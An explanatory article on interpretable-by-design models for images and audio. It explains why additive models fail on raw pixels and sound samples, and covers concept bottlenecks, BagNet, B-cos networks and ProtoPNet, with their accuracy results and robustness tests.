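# Interpretable models for images and audio: why learned concepts on top of raw input dimensions are hard to build

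## Why methods that work on tables fail on pixels and sound waves

Interpretable machine learning builds models whose predictions a person can follow. Researchers first developed its methods on tables such as medical records, loan applications and court files, where every column has a name and a meaning. A model for such data can be a short list of rules or a handful of curves, and it often predicts about as well as far more complicated models. But the programs that recognise birds, tumours or spoken words from images and sound recordings are mostly large neural networks with millions of internal numbers. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to rebuild these networks so that a person can check how they reach their predictions. In all these attempts, the model must turn a photograph or recording into meaningful units before it can use them in a way a person can follow, and that first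 step is itself hard to follow.

A model is interpretable by design when people can see why it gave an answer by looking at the calculation that produced it. The usual alternative is to keep a "black box", a model whose formula is too complicated to understand or is kept secret by a company, and fit a second, simpler model to imitate it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued against this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. If the imitation always matched the original, nobody would need the original. So the two must sometimes differ, and if they agree nine times in ten, the explanation is wrong in the remaining cases, which the user can't identify.

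An approximation can match a model's outputs and still use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear approximation to it in which race mattered, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so an approximation can use race even if the original model does not. For images, the usual post hoc explanation is a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the answer. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the evidence that it is a "Siberian husky" and one for the evidence that it is a "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Saliency maps show which parts of the image matter, but not how the network uses them.

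### Columns a person can read

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes two extremes of data. In tabular data, each feature means something on its own, such as age, number of past strokes, or whether a patient has congestive heart failure. In raw data, such as images, sound files or text, a single pixel, bit or word is not useful alone. What counts as interpretable therefore depends on the data. Using fewer columns usually makes a model of tabular data easier to read, but using only a few pixels would not do the same for an image classifier.

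The model that shows most clearly what a readable column buys is the generalized additive model, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1986:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here y is the outcome and E[y] its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of yes. Each xᵢ is one column, each fᵢ is a curve that turns the value in that column into a contribution, and b is a baseline. The function g puts the probability on a scale where contributions can add up, usually the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Koike (2026), in *BAM*, illustrates the formula with disease risk from a health check-up. With numbers invented for the purpose, one patient might look like this:

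| Column | Patient's value | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline b | | −3.0 |
| Age | 62 years | +1.1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 150 mmHg | +0.7 |
| Body mass index | 31 | +0.4 |
| Smoking | no | −0.2 |
| Sum | | −1.0 |

Log-odds of −1.0 correspond to a risk of 27%. If the blood-pressure curve passes through −0.1 at 120 mmHg, the same patient with that pressure would have log-odds of −1.8 and a risk of 14%. A doctor can plot the blood-pressure curve and object if it starts to climb in the wrong place. The plots show the whole model, because the model only adds the values on the curves.

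Software learns the curves from data. The best-known method of this kind, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), repeatedly picks a column and a threshold, such as age 55, and raises or lowers the score slightly for everyone above it. After thousands of rounds, the steps for each column add up to that column's curve. Some tables need more than single curves, so an extended version adds terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for pairs of columns, which a person can view as heat maps. In Koike's tests on bicycle rentals, these terms cut the EBM's typical error from 99.8 to 49.4. Even on tables, though, some curves are easier to read than others, and Koike complains that the learned shapes are often too jagged for a practitioner to compare with what the profession already knows.

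### How close readable models come on tables

Rudin's best-known claim is that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. Its clearest support comes from credit data that the US scoring company FICO released for a public challenge. In lecture slides also titled *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Barnett and colleagues report a decision tree for these data, which asks one yes-or-no question after another until it reaches an answer, or leaf. Ordinary tree-building software picks the question that looks best for the top of the tree and never revisits that choice. Their algorithm, GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees), searches over whole trees and discards branches of the search that cannot lead to a better one. It took 8.1 seconds to produce a tree with seven leaves and six questions from 10,000 cases and more than 1,900 yes-or-no features. The tree was right 72% of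 the time, compared with 73% for the best opaque model.

Several groups have compared additive models with other methods on many datasets. *GAM(e) changer or not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) tested five additive models and six common methods on twelve tables. In classification, the best opaque method never beat the best additive model by more than 0.012 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The regression results are less favourable to additive models than the paper's summary suggests. At the largest gap, the best additive model's error was 0.060, almost 50% higher than the best opaque method's 0.041. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common ones on twenty tables, searched extensively for good settings (68,500 runs), and found no strict trade-off between performance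 and interpretability.

The comparison above needs correcting, because in the newest results the best opaque models are well ahead of the EBM. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark of 51 hand-picked tables that ranks methods by Elo rating, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the November 2026 ranking, which has 99 entries. After tuning, the EBM is rated 1,254 and XGBoost, a popular opaque method that adds up many decision trees, is rated 1,359, which means XGBoost would win about 65 times in 100. With default settings the two are nearly level. The leader, an opaque model named Kumo-Tabular, is rated 1,957, which would give it more than fifty wins over the EBM for each loss. Many of the methods near the top are neural networks that were pretrained before being applied to the table at hand. The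 best achievable accuracy on credit data may also have risen since the seven-leaf tree. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), one such network, TabPFN-3, beat the strongest tree-based method on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

Elo ratings depend only on wins, so a lead in the third decimal place counts as much as a large one. Still, it is no longer generally true that readable models perform as well as opaque ones on tables. They do stay close to the opaque methods most people used until recently, which is far better than they do on pixels.

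Rudin's argument rests on more than benchmark scores. She recalls that in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to read the models exposed faults in the data, and fixing those faults brought significant gains. A benchmark whose data never changes cannot measure such gains. Rudin and colleagues also offer a reason why simple models should do well on tables. Many problems have a large set of different models with almost the same error, which they call the Rashomon set, and the larger the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model.

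*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 tables using public software: scikit-learn for linear models and ordinary trees, InterpretML for EBMs, GOSDT for optimal trees, and PySR for short algebraic formulas. EBMs and the formulas performed best when the target was a number, but when it was a yes or no, the ranking changed from table to table. The study included no opaque models, so it helps with choosing among readable methods but doesn't show how they compare with opaque ones.

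### The same sum on a photograph and a sound

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, has three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. That makes 150,528 inputs, and an additive model would need a curve for each. In one photograph of a bird, the pixel at row 100, column 80 lies on the dark edge of the beak and has a red value of 0.1. If the picture shifts one pixel to the right, that position shows sky instead, with a red value of 0.9. The curve for that input now returns a different contribution, as do the curves for pixels along every other edge in the picture, even though the bird hasn't changed. A jump like that in a blood-pressure column would be information about the patient, but here it only reflects where the camera pointed.

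Training could find curves that ignore the shift, but the model would then also ignore how the pixels are arranged. Suppose the score must stay the same however far the picture slides, with pixels that leave on one side coming back on the other. A given shade of red must then contribute the same amount wherever it lands, so all the red curves must be identical up to a constant, and likewise for green and blue. The sum then depends only on how many pixels have each value in each colour, so shuffling the photograph's 50,176 pixels would not change the score. Such a model might separate sunsets from forests, but it could not tell a beak from a claw.

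The problem is worse for sound. Speech is commonly recorded at 16,000 samples of air pressure a second, so a ten-second clip has more inputs than the photograph. At that rate, a steady tone of 1,000 cycles a second repeats every 16 samples. If the recorder starts eight samples later, a delay of half a thousandth of a second, every sample changes sign (0.6 becomes −0.6), but no listener could hear the difference. If the curves are straight lines through zero, every contribution changes sign too, and a sum that counted in favour of "flute" now counts equally against it. Requiring that delays not change the score forces the model to use one curve for all samples, as with the photograph, and the score then stays the same when the clip is played backwards.

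Engineers usually convert sound into a spectrogram first, a picture of the energy at each frequency over time. This solves the problem of flipping signs but not the others, since a bird call that comes a second later still appears in different columns of the picture.

Adding pair terms doesn't solve the problem, because the photograph has about 11 billion pairs of inputs and a beak involves hundreds of pixels at once. Sparse trees fail for the same reason as curves. They would ask questions like "is the red value at row 100, column 80 above 0.4?", which nobody would ask about a bird. The Rashomon argument doesn't help either, because however many good models there are for a photograph, none is simple in terms of single pixels.

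### Putting concepts in between

Neural networks for images handle shifts by applying the same small filter at every position, so when a bird's beak moves within the image, the filter's response moves with it. Many layers of such filters form the backbone, the large network that turns raw input into internal features. The backbone is opaque. It produces a long list of numbers for each position on a coarse grid. Each list is a point in the latent space, which has one dimension per number, and the network treats two image regions as similar if their points are close together. Ordinary training does not ensure that a person would also call those regions similar.

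Each feature also has a receptive field, the region of the input that can affect it. With filters three pixels wide, a feature in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, one in the second layer on 5 by 5, and one in the third on 7 by 7. In a deep network, the field extends far beyond the patch where the feature seems to sit. A model may therefore show one part of an image as its evidence even though the surroundings also shaped the feature, which Rudin and colleagues list among their open problems.

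The Neural Basis Model is an example of how additive models are applied to images in practice. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan designed it at Meta to need less computation than other additive models, and they describe it in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*. One small network learns about a hundred base curves, and each column's curve is a weighted mix of them. The model does well on tables. On the FICO data, it scored 0.805 on a measure of how reliably a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, while an opaque network scored 0.794. The paper also reports results on two sets of bird photographs. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, in which annotators marked and described the parts of each bird. iNaturalist Birds has about 430,000 photographs of 1,486 species but no marked parts.

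But the Neural Basis Model, which is additive, receives each of these photographs as a table row of 278 named attribute scores, not as pixels. To produce the scores, a ResNet50 backbone first turns each 448-by-448-pixel image into 2,048 features at each position of a 14-by-14 grid. Linear classifiers trained on CUB's part labels then score every position for attributes such as orange legs, striped wings or a needle-shaped beak. The image's score for each attribute is the highest score at any position. The paper explicitly assumes such an intermediate layer and leaves working directly on pixels to future research.

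On CUB, the additive model named the right species 76.8% of the time, or 77.7% with pair terms, and an opaque network reached 76.8%. All of these models worked from the same 278 scores, so the comparison shows that the additive model loses no accuracy compared with the opaque network when predicting species from scores, which repeats the earlier result for tables. It doesn't measure how much information was lost between the photograph and the scores, so it doesn't establish that Rudin's claim carries over to images.

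Most attempts to make image and audio models readable use this two-part design. A concept predictor h turns the raw input x into concept scores, c = h(x), where each concept should match something a person recognises. A label predictor g, often just a weighted sum, turns the scores into an answer, y = g(c). Concept bottleneck models use a list of concepts that people wrote, while prototype models such as ProtoPNet score a new image by how closely it resembles stored pieces of training photographs. In both cases g can be as readable as the risk table above, and h contains the backbone. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully from partially interpretable models and prefer the former for tables. For images they accept networks with readable intermediate steps, and claim that these lose no accuracy. The claim about accuracy needs its own evidence, because the design has to meet three requirements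 that mostly don't arise with tables of measurements.

One requirement is grounding, which means that a concept's score must depend on the evidence a person would use to judge that concept. A blood-pressure column in a table is grounded because its values come from a cuff. A score for "webbed feet" comes from a backbone network, and if most web-footed birds in the training photographs sit on water, the score can rise with the presence of water and stay high when the feet are out of the frame. The label predictor would still add up the concept scores correctly, but its explanation would be false.

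Completeness means that the concepts together contain all the information in the input about the label. If two gulls differ only in leg colour and no concept covers leg colour, no label predictor that uses only the concepts can distinguish them. This never puts an interpretable model at a disadvantage on a table, where a black-box model uses the same columns, but it can on images, where the black-box model uses the whole photograph and the label predictor gets only the concepts.

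The last requirement is that the model has no leakage, which is information about the label that reaches the prediction through or around the concept scores without being part of what the concepts mean. Suppose the score for "curved beak" is 0.91 for one species and 0.94 for another whose beak is just as curved. A person reads both as "yes, curved", but the label predictor can use the difference of 0.03 to identify the species, which raises accuracy and makes the explanation worse. Training encourages leakage most when the concept list is incomplete, because it rewards correct labels and the listed concepts alone don't carry enough information to predict them.

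## BagNet and B-cos networks: traceable sums without named concepts

Single pixels mean nothing on their own, so a modest fix to the additive model is to add up contributions from small patches of the image instead. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, which does this. The name comes from the "bag-of-features" methods that led object recognition before deep learning. Those methods counted how often certain small patterns occurred in an image and ignored where they occurred. BagNet keeps the counting but uses a neural network to learn the patterns.

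### Scoring patches and adding the scores

BagNet is a modified ResNet-50. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of its three-pixel-wide filters with filters one pixel wide. These don't enlarge the receptive field, so each feature in the last layer depends on at most a square of q by q pixels. They trained versions with q = 9, 17 and 33. The largest patch covers about 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph.

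The network computes 2,048 features for each of many overlapping patches. One linear classifier, the same for every patch, turns these features into a score for each class, and the score for the whole image is the average:

s_c(x) = (1/N) · Σₚ v_c · h(xₚ)

Here xₚ is one of the N patches, h is the network that computes its features, and v_c holds the classifier's weights for class c. A standard last step, called softmax, turns the class scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. With invented numbers, four patches and two classes of fish might look like this:

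| Patch | Score for "tench" | Score for "goldfish" |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers against green | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Flank of the fish | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Tail of the fish | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Grass | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Average | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The probability of "tench" is e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%. If someone covers the fingers with a grey square that scores zero for both classes, the averages become 0.5 and 0.75, the probability of "tench" drops to 44%, and the answer changes to "goldfish". In BagNet, the other three rows stay the same as long as the square doesn't overlap their patches, whereas in an ordinary network, covering the fingers could also change how much the flank counts. The heat map therefore shows the actual patch scores that BagNet averages and where in the image each one comes from.

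In exchange, BagNet discards all information about how the patches are arranged, so shuffling them leaves the score unchanged, just as shuffling pixels did in the additive pixel model. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five unconnected wheels would carry more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, BagNet with 17-pixel patches had the true category among its five best guesses for 80.5% of images. That is level with AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. With 33-pixel patches the figure rose to 87.6%, compared with at most 75% for older bag-of-features methods and 90.1% for VGG-16, an ordinary deep network. The BagNet paper plots the accuracy for 9-pixel patches but doesn't print the number. The correlation between BagNet's class scores and those of VGG-16 is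 0.70 with 9-pixel patches, 0.79 with 17-pixel patches and 0.88 with 33-pixel patches. BagNet processes 155 images a second, against 570 for ResNet-50, because it shrinks the image less as it passes through the network.

A gap of 2.5 points to VGG-16 is small for a model that can't tell a face from the same features rearranged. But Brendel and Bethge conclude that local patterns are enough for ImageNet, so the accuracy may not carry over to tasks where arrangement matters. Researchers who want to use both local patterns and their arrangement have to add a second component. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a paper on a group of muscle diseases, combines a 33-pixel BagNet with a "global" branch. The exact sum over patches then covers only the BagNet branch.

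### Why a patch counts

A deep network computes each BagNet contribution as a function of 33 × 33 × 3 = 3,267 numbers, so nobody can plot it like the blood-pressure curve in the disease-risk table. Brendel and Bethge are careful to use "interpretability" only for the way evidence from patches combines into a decision.

They looked at the highest-scoring patches for each class in the test photographs to find out what the patches had in common. The tench patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for photographs. Patches of text were evidence for "book jacket", so text on T-shirts and websites led to errors. One photograph of a cleaver was misclassified as "Granny Smith" because the edges of cut cucumber in it resembled an apple.

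These are discoveries about the model, and a saliency map of an opaque network would have been weaker evidence for them. However, the people looking at the patches supplied the word "fingers". The patch might score highly because of its skin colour, the edge between hand and background, or the green, and the sum would be the same in each case. The exact size of a patch's score may not matter much either. When Brendel and Bethge replaced every score with 1 or 0, depending on whether it passed a threshold, the best thresholds lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 points.

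The maps also locate evidence that other networks use. Brendel and Bethge covered the 100 small squares that a map ranked highest and measured how far ResNet-50's confidence in its leading class fell. Covering the squares chosen by the 17-pixel BagNet's map lowered it to 0.26 on average. The best of four saliency methods, all of which had access to ResNet-50's internals, lowered it only to 0.38.

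### A unit that rewards alignment

BagNet's sum is exact because distant patches never interact, but most strong image networks mix information from the whole picture. Transformers do this from the first layer through attention, which updates each patch's features using those of all the others. *SAP-ViT* (2026), a transformer for medical images, also splits each class score into one term per patch. But by the last layer, each patch's features contain information from other patches, so *SAP-ViT* can only approximately map the evidence back to the image.

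Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele left the receptive field alone and changed the arithmetic of the single unit. They introduced the result in *B-cos Networks* (2022), and Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, extended it to modern architectures. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds the products. The result equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w), where ‖x‖ is the length of x and the cosine measures alignment: 1 if x and w point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. A B-cos unit fixes the length of the weights at one, written ŵ, and multiplies by a further power of the cosine:

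B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ · x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear unit. With B = 2, the usual setting, inputs that are poorly aligned with the weights lose much of their effect. Take x = (3, 4), which has length 5. A unit with ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as x and outputs 5. A unit with ŵ = (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with x, so it outputs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, while an ordinary linear unit with the same weights would output 3.

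For any one input the extra factor is just a number, and one can multiply it into the weights. On this x, the unit with ŵ = (1, 0) is a plain weighted sum with weights (0.6, 0). Doing the same for every unit turns each layer l into a matrix W̃ₗ, and a product of matrices is again a matrix:

f(x) = W̃_L ⋯ W̃₂ W̃₁ x = W(x) x

Suppose a unit in a second layer has ŵ = (0.8, 0.6) and receives the outputs 5 and 1.8. Its cosine with them is 0.956, and its output is 4.86. Multiplying the two layers' cosine-scaled weights together gives the weights (0.803, 0.612) on the original x. The first input contributes 2.41 and the second 2.45, which sum to the output. In a full network, the same multiplication gives the exact contribution of every pixel to every class score.

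The matrix W(x) is valid only for the input that produced it. If the second input in the example drops from 4 to 0, the output becomes 2.23, although subtracting its contribution would predict 2.41. A person can use a BagNet score to predict what happens when a patch is removed. A B-cos contribution is less informative because it only gives an input's share of the output for the current image.

Ordinary networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, also collapse into one matrix, apart from constants called biases that the units add. But *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out that the weights of these ordinary networks generally can't be read as a match with the input. B-cos networks drop the biases, so the sum is complete, and rely on training to make W(x) readable.

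A B-cos unit can never output more than ‖x‖, and it reaches that value only when its weights point along x. The network as a whole reaches its maximum only if every unit does. Training raises the score for the correct class, so it should turn the weights in every layer towards patterns that recur in pictures of that class. Böhle and colleagues display the relevant row of W(x) as a colour image, and the image often looks like the object.

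This puts pressure on the weights, which can lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 sharpened the maps but reduced accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%. *B-cos LM* (2025), which converts language models, found that at B = 2.5 the best-aligned pairs of weights and inputs matched more closely than at lower values of B, while some others hardly matched at all. Networks can also meet the training objective in unwanted ways. Some of Böhle's image networks learned to draw large positive contributions for all classes from the edges of the picture, then use the object to subtract from the wrong classes. The maps showed this correctly but were useless to a reader until the researchers changed the training targets.

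### Accuracy and conversion

B-cos networks are nearly as accurate as the ordinary networks they replace, with some exceptions. On ImageNet, Böhle and colleagues' B-cos ResNet-50 had a top-1 accuracy (counting only the first guess) of 75.9%, 0.2 points below the original. The largest drop among eleven convolutional networks with standard training was 2.0 points. With longer training, a B-cos ResNet-152 reached 80.2%, but the B-cos version of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer design, scored 5.0 points below its original. Among transformers, the smallest lost 10.3 points and the large ones lost almost nothing.

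Attention fits into the scheme because, for a given image, it is a weighted sum of patch features. However, transformers also add learned numbers to each patch to mark its position, and part of the class score comes from these numbers. A map over pixels leaves that part out, so the contributions add up exactly to the whole score only for the convolutional networks.

Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converted existing networks. An ordinary network is already nearly a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases. They rewrote its first layer to accept six colour channels (red, green, blue and their complements), which allows colour maps and lets dark pixels contribute. This doesn't change the network's outputs. Then they set B to 2, deleted the biases and continued training. The table gives first-guess accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

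| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| Smallest transformer (ViT-Ti) | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| Largest transformer (ViT-L) | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 |

Across twelve networks, conversion beat training from scratch by 2.5 points on average and reached the same accuracy about five times faster. Five converted networks also beat the ordinary networks they came from, though some of that gain may come from the extra training. The weakest result came from the newer ResNet-50 weights, where conversion lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. The 75.9% that Arya and colleagues use for comparison comes from the short training run, whereas Böhle's long run had produced a B-cos ResNet-50 with 79.5%, better than the converted one. All the ordinary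 networks in these comparisons date from 2022 or earlier, so matching them does not mean matching the best opaque models of 2026.

Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a sentence, into a B-cos network, and kept much of its ability to recognise categories it had never trained on. Other researchers have since used B-cos units for tasks beyond classification, such as image generation in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025).

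### Testing where the evidence lies

Böhle and colleagues tested the maps with the grid pointing game. They arranged nine photographs of different classes in a three-by-three grid, computed the map for one class, and measured how much of its positive contribution fell on that class's photograph. A map spread evenly over the grid would score 11%. The B-cos ResNet-50's own maps scored 90.2%. Integrated Gradients, a popular post hoc method, scored 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on the ordinary ResNet-50. For transformers, they used grids of four photographs, where an even spread would score 25%, and the B-cos versions scored between 70% and 87%.

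Removing the biases was essential. When Arya and colleagues converted a small ResNet but kept its biases, the score was 47.2%. Without the biases, it was 87.6%, and accuracy was no worse.

A map's score in the game depends on whether it highlights the right photograph, regardless of what it highlights within that photograph. If a network relies on water instead of webbed feet, a map that highlights only water can still get a perfect score. The map isn't at fault, since a person who sees it can catch the failure of grounding. But a high score doesn't show that the network is free of such failures.

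### From "where" to "what"

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classes B-cos networks as attribution-based models and lists concept-based models separately. Schiele's own group accepts this distinction in *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which says that B-cos maps highlight important pixels but don't explain which concepts the model uses. In the paper's example, the network labels a photograph of basketball "volleyball". The maps for the two classes show which parts of the image supported each class, but not why the network confused them.

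Every internal feature of a B-cos network has its own exact map. Böhle and colleagues used these maps to examine some of the strongest features and found ones for bicycle wheels, red beaks and faces with headgear, but these were selected examples. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues drew internal channels at random and asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable they were, the ratings were poor.

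To fix this, FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the features at each position as a mixture of a few entries from a long learned dictionary. The dictionary has 8,192 or 16,384 entries, of which at most 8 to 32 are active at a position, and the later layers receive only this mixture. Because the autoencoder's scores also have no biases, pixel contributions add up exactly to a concept score, and concept contributions add up exactly to the class score. In one picture, a "yellow" concept supplies 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The change lowers ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%, and the volunteers rated the new concepts far higher than the raw channels. Showing the pixel maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by a further half point on a five-point scale.

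This answers a good part of the objection. In the basketball photograph, four concepts contribute to both classes, and the researchers describe them as balls, jerseys, people in shirts, and limbs. But the researchers supplied these descriptions themselves. When they had a program name the same four concepts and picked the best of its three suggestions for each, they got "balls", "jerseys", "rugby" and "flexible". The first two match the researchers' descriptions, but the last two are doubtful. They also found a small set of concepts in a middle layer that contributes to every decision, and accuracy collapses without it. A person can trace exactly what these concepts add to each score, but it is hard to name something present in every photograph.

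*SIC* (2025) uses example images instead of words. It keeps the exact B-cos maps but bases its decision on how similar a new image is to representative examples from the training images, which a person can look at.

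## ProtoPNet: classifying birds by comparison with pieces of training photographs

Explaining a decision with example images is an older idea than SIC. Its best-known version is the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet), which Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). Birdwatchers often justify an identification by saying that the head and wing bars look like a clay-colored sparrow's. ProtoPNet similarly compares parts of an image with stored pieces of training photographs, called prototypes, and adds up the results for each species.

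### From photograph to vote

The backbone turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, one for every 32 by 32 pixels. It represents each position as a point in the latent space, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version. A prototype is a point in the same space. Each species has ten prototypes, so a model for the 200 species in CUB has 2,000.

For each prototype, the model computes the squared distance d² to each of the photograph's 49 points and converts it into a similarity:

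s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. At large distances the fraction is close to 1 and the similarity is close to 0. An exact match gives log(1/ε), which is 9.2 if ε is 0.0001. The model then keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities (max pooling). This maximum measures how strongly the prototype appears anywhere in the picture, so a bird can still score highly if it sits in a different corner.

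In the paper's example, the photograph shows a clay-colored sparrow. The photograph's highest similarity to a prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head is 3.954, and its highest similarity to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head is 1.447. By the formula, these scores correspond to squared distances d² of about 0.02 and 0.31. At small distances, each halving of d² adds about 0.69 to the similarity, so close matches score much higher than loose ones.

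The last step computes a weighted sum of the prototypes' similarity scores for each species. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. With these weights, the two head prototypes alone would give the clay-colored sparrow 3.954 − 0.724 = 3.23 and the Brewer's sparrow 1.447 − 1.977 = −0.53. Softmax then converts these sums into probabilities, as in BagNet.

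A person can read this vote much like the disease-risk table, with a similarity in place of each curve's contribution. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the paper shows similarities of 6.499 for the head and 4.392 for the wing, each next to the matching piece of training photograph. But the complete table behind a single species' score has 4,000 numbers, 2,000 similarities and 2,000 weights, according to Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*.

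### Three stages of training

ProtoPNet learns from species labels alone, without anyone marking heads or wings. In the first stage, training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together and leaves the weights of the vote fixed. It minimises

cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

where cross-entropy is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the other two terms. The cluster term, Clst, takes the smallest squared distance between any point of a training photograph and any prototype of the correct species, and averages it over all photographs. The separation term, Sep, is the same average for prototypes of the wrong species, with a minus sign. If a photograph's nearest correct prototype is at a squared distance of 0.1 and its nearest wrong one at 0.5, it contributes 0.1 to Clst and −0.5 to Sep. Training can lower the sum by pulling the correct prototype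 closer or pushing the wrong one away.

After this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any particular photograph. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest backbone output from any training photograph of the same species. From then on, the prototype is identical to the backbone's output at one position in that photograph.

Moving the prototypes could change the model's answers, so Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much the scores can change. If the moves are short enough, the correct species loses at most m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) points and every other species gains at most that much. Here m is the number of prototypes per species and δ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the prototypes may move. With ten prototypes per species, this limit is never below 6.9 points, so the theorem guarantees that the answer stays the same only for photographs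 on which the correct species leads by at least 13.9 points. The theorem also covers only accuracy, and a prototype can move without changing any answer but still end up attached to a picture that misleads a reader.

The third stage adjusts only the weights of the vote. A penalty pushes the negative weights towards zero, so the model relies less on reasoning such as "this is not a crow, so it is more likely a wren".

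To show a prototype to a person, the software enlarges the 7-by-7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. It marks the matching region in a new photograph the same way. The model does not use these rectangles in its calculation.

### Accuracy on birds

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks with the same backbones. They cropped every CUB photograph to the bird, using outlines supplied with the dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

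| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

ProtoPNet loses at most 3.5 points of accuracy, and with the two VGG backbones it gains accuracy. Adding up the votes of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, a strong opaque network of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes to look at. Accuracy was much lower without cropping. On whole photographs, three single ProtoPNets scored between 72.7% and 75.7%, and together they reached 80.8%, while the best network in the paper's comparison reached 86.5%.

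These figures may be slightly too high. Carmichael and colleagues inspected the original code and found that accuracy on the test photographs had influenced training. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues retrained the DenseNet-121 version with that code for *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) and got 78.3% instead of 80.2%.

Even so, ProtoPNet is better evidence for Rudin's claim about images than the Neural Basis Model, because it starts from pixels. It is still unclear whether its similarity scores measure the visual resemblance that the pictures suggest.

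### Similar to the network, similar to a person

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's explanations work only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. Training doesn't ensure this, because the cluster and separation terms use only species labels. Any pattern that separates the species will satisfy them, whether it is the shape of the beak or the colour of the water behind the bird.

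Chen and colleagues checked their prototypes by eye. The patches nearest to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those nearest to another were all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. They report that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same feature, and that most exceptions are background prototypes, which software can find and remove. The premise therefore often seems to hold on ordinary photographs. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for cases where it fails and found them in both directions.

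In their "head on stomach" experiment, they chose a prototype of a bird's head that the network had correctly matched to the head in a test photograph. They then searched for noise that, when added to the photograph, would lower the similarity at the head and raise it elsewhere, such as at the stomach. No colour value could change by more than 8 steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice. The network still named the correct species but now matched the prototype to the stomach, sometimes with a higher similarity than it had given the real head. To measure how often this works, they took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move the match for each of the five strongest prototypes to an arbitrary place. At least one of the five matches moved in 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34.

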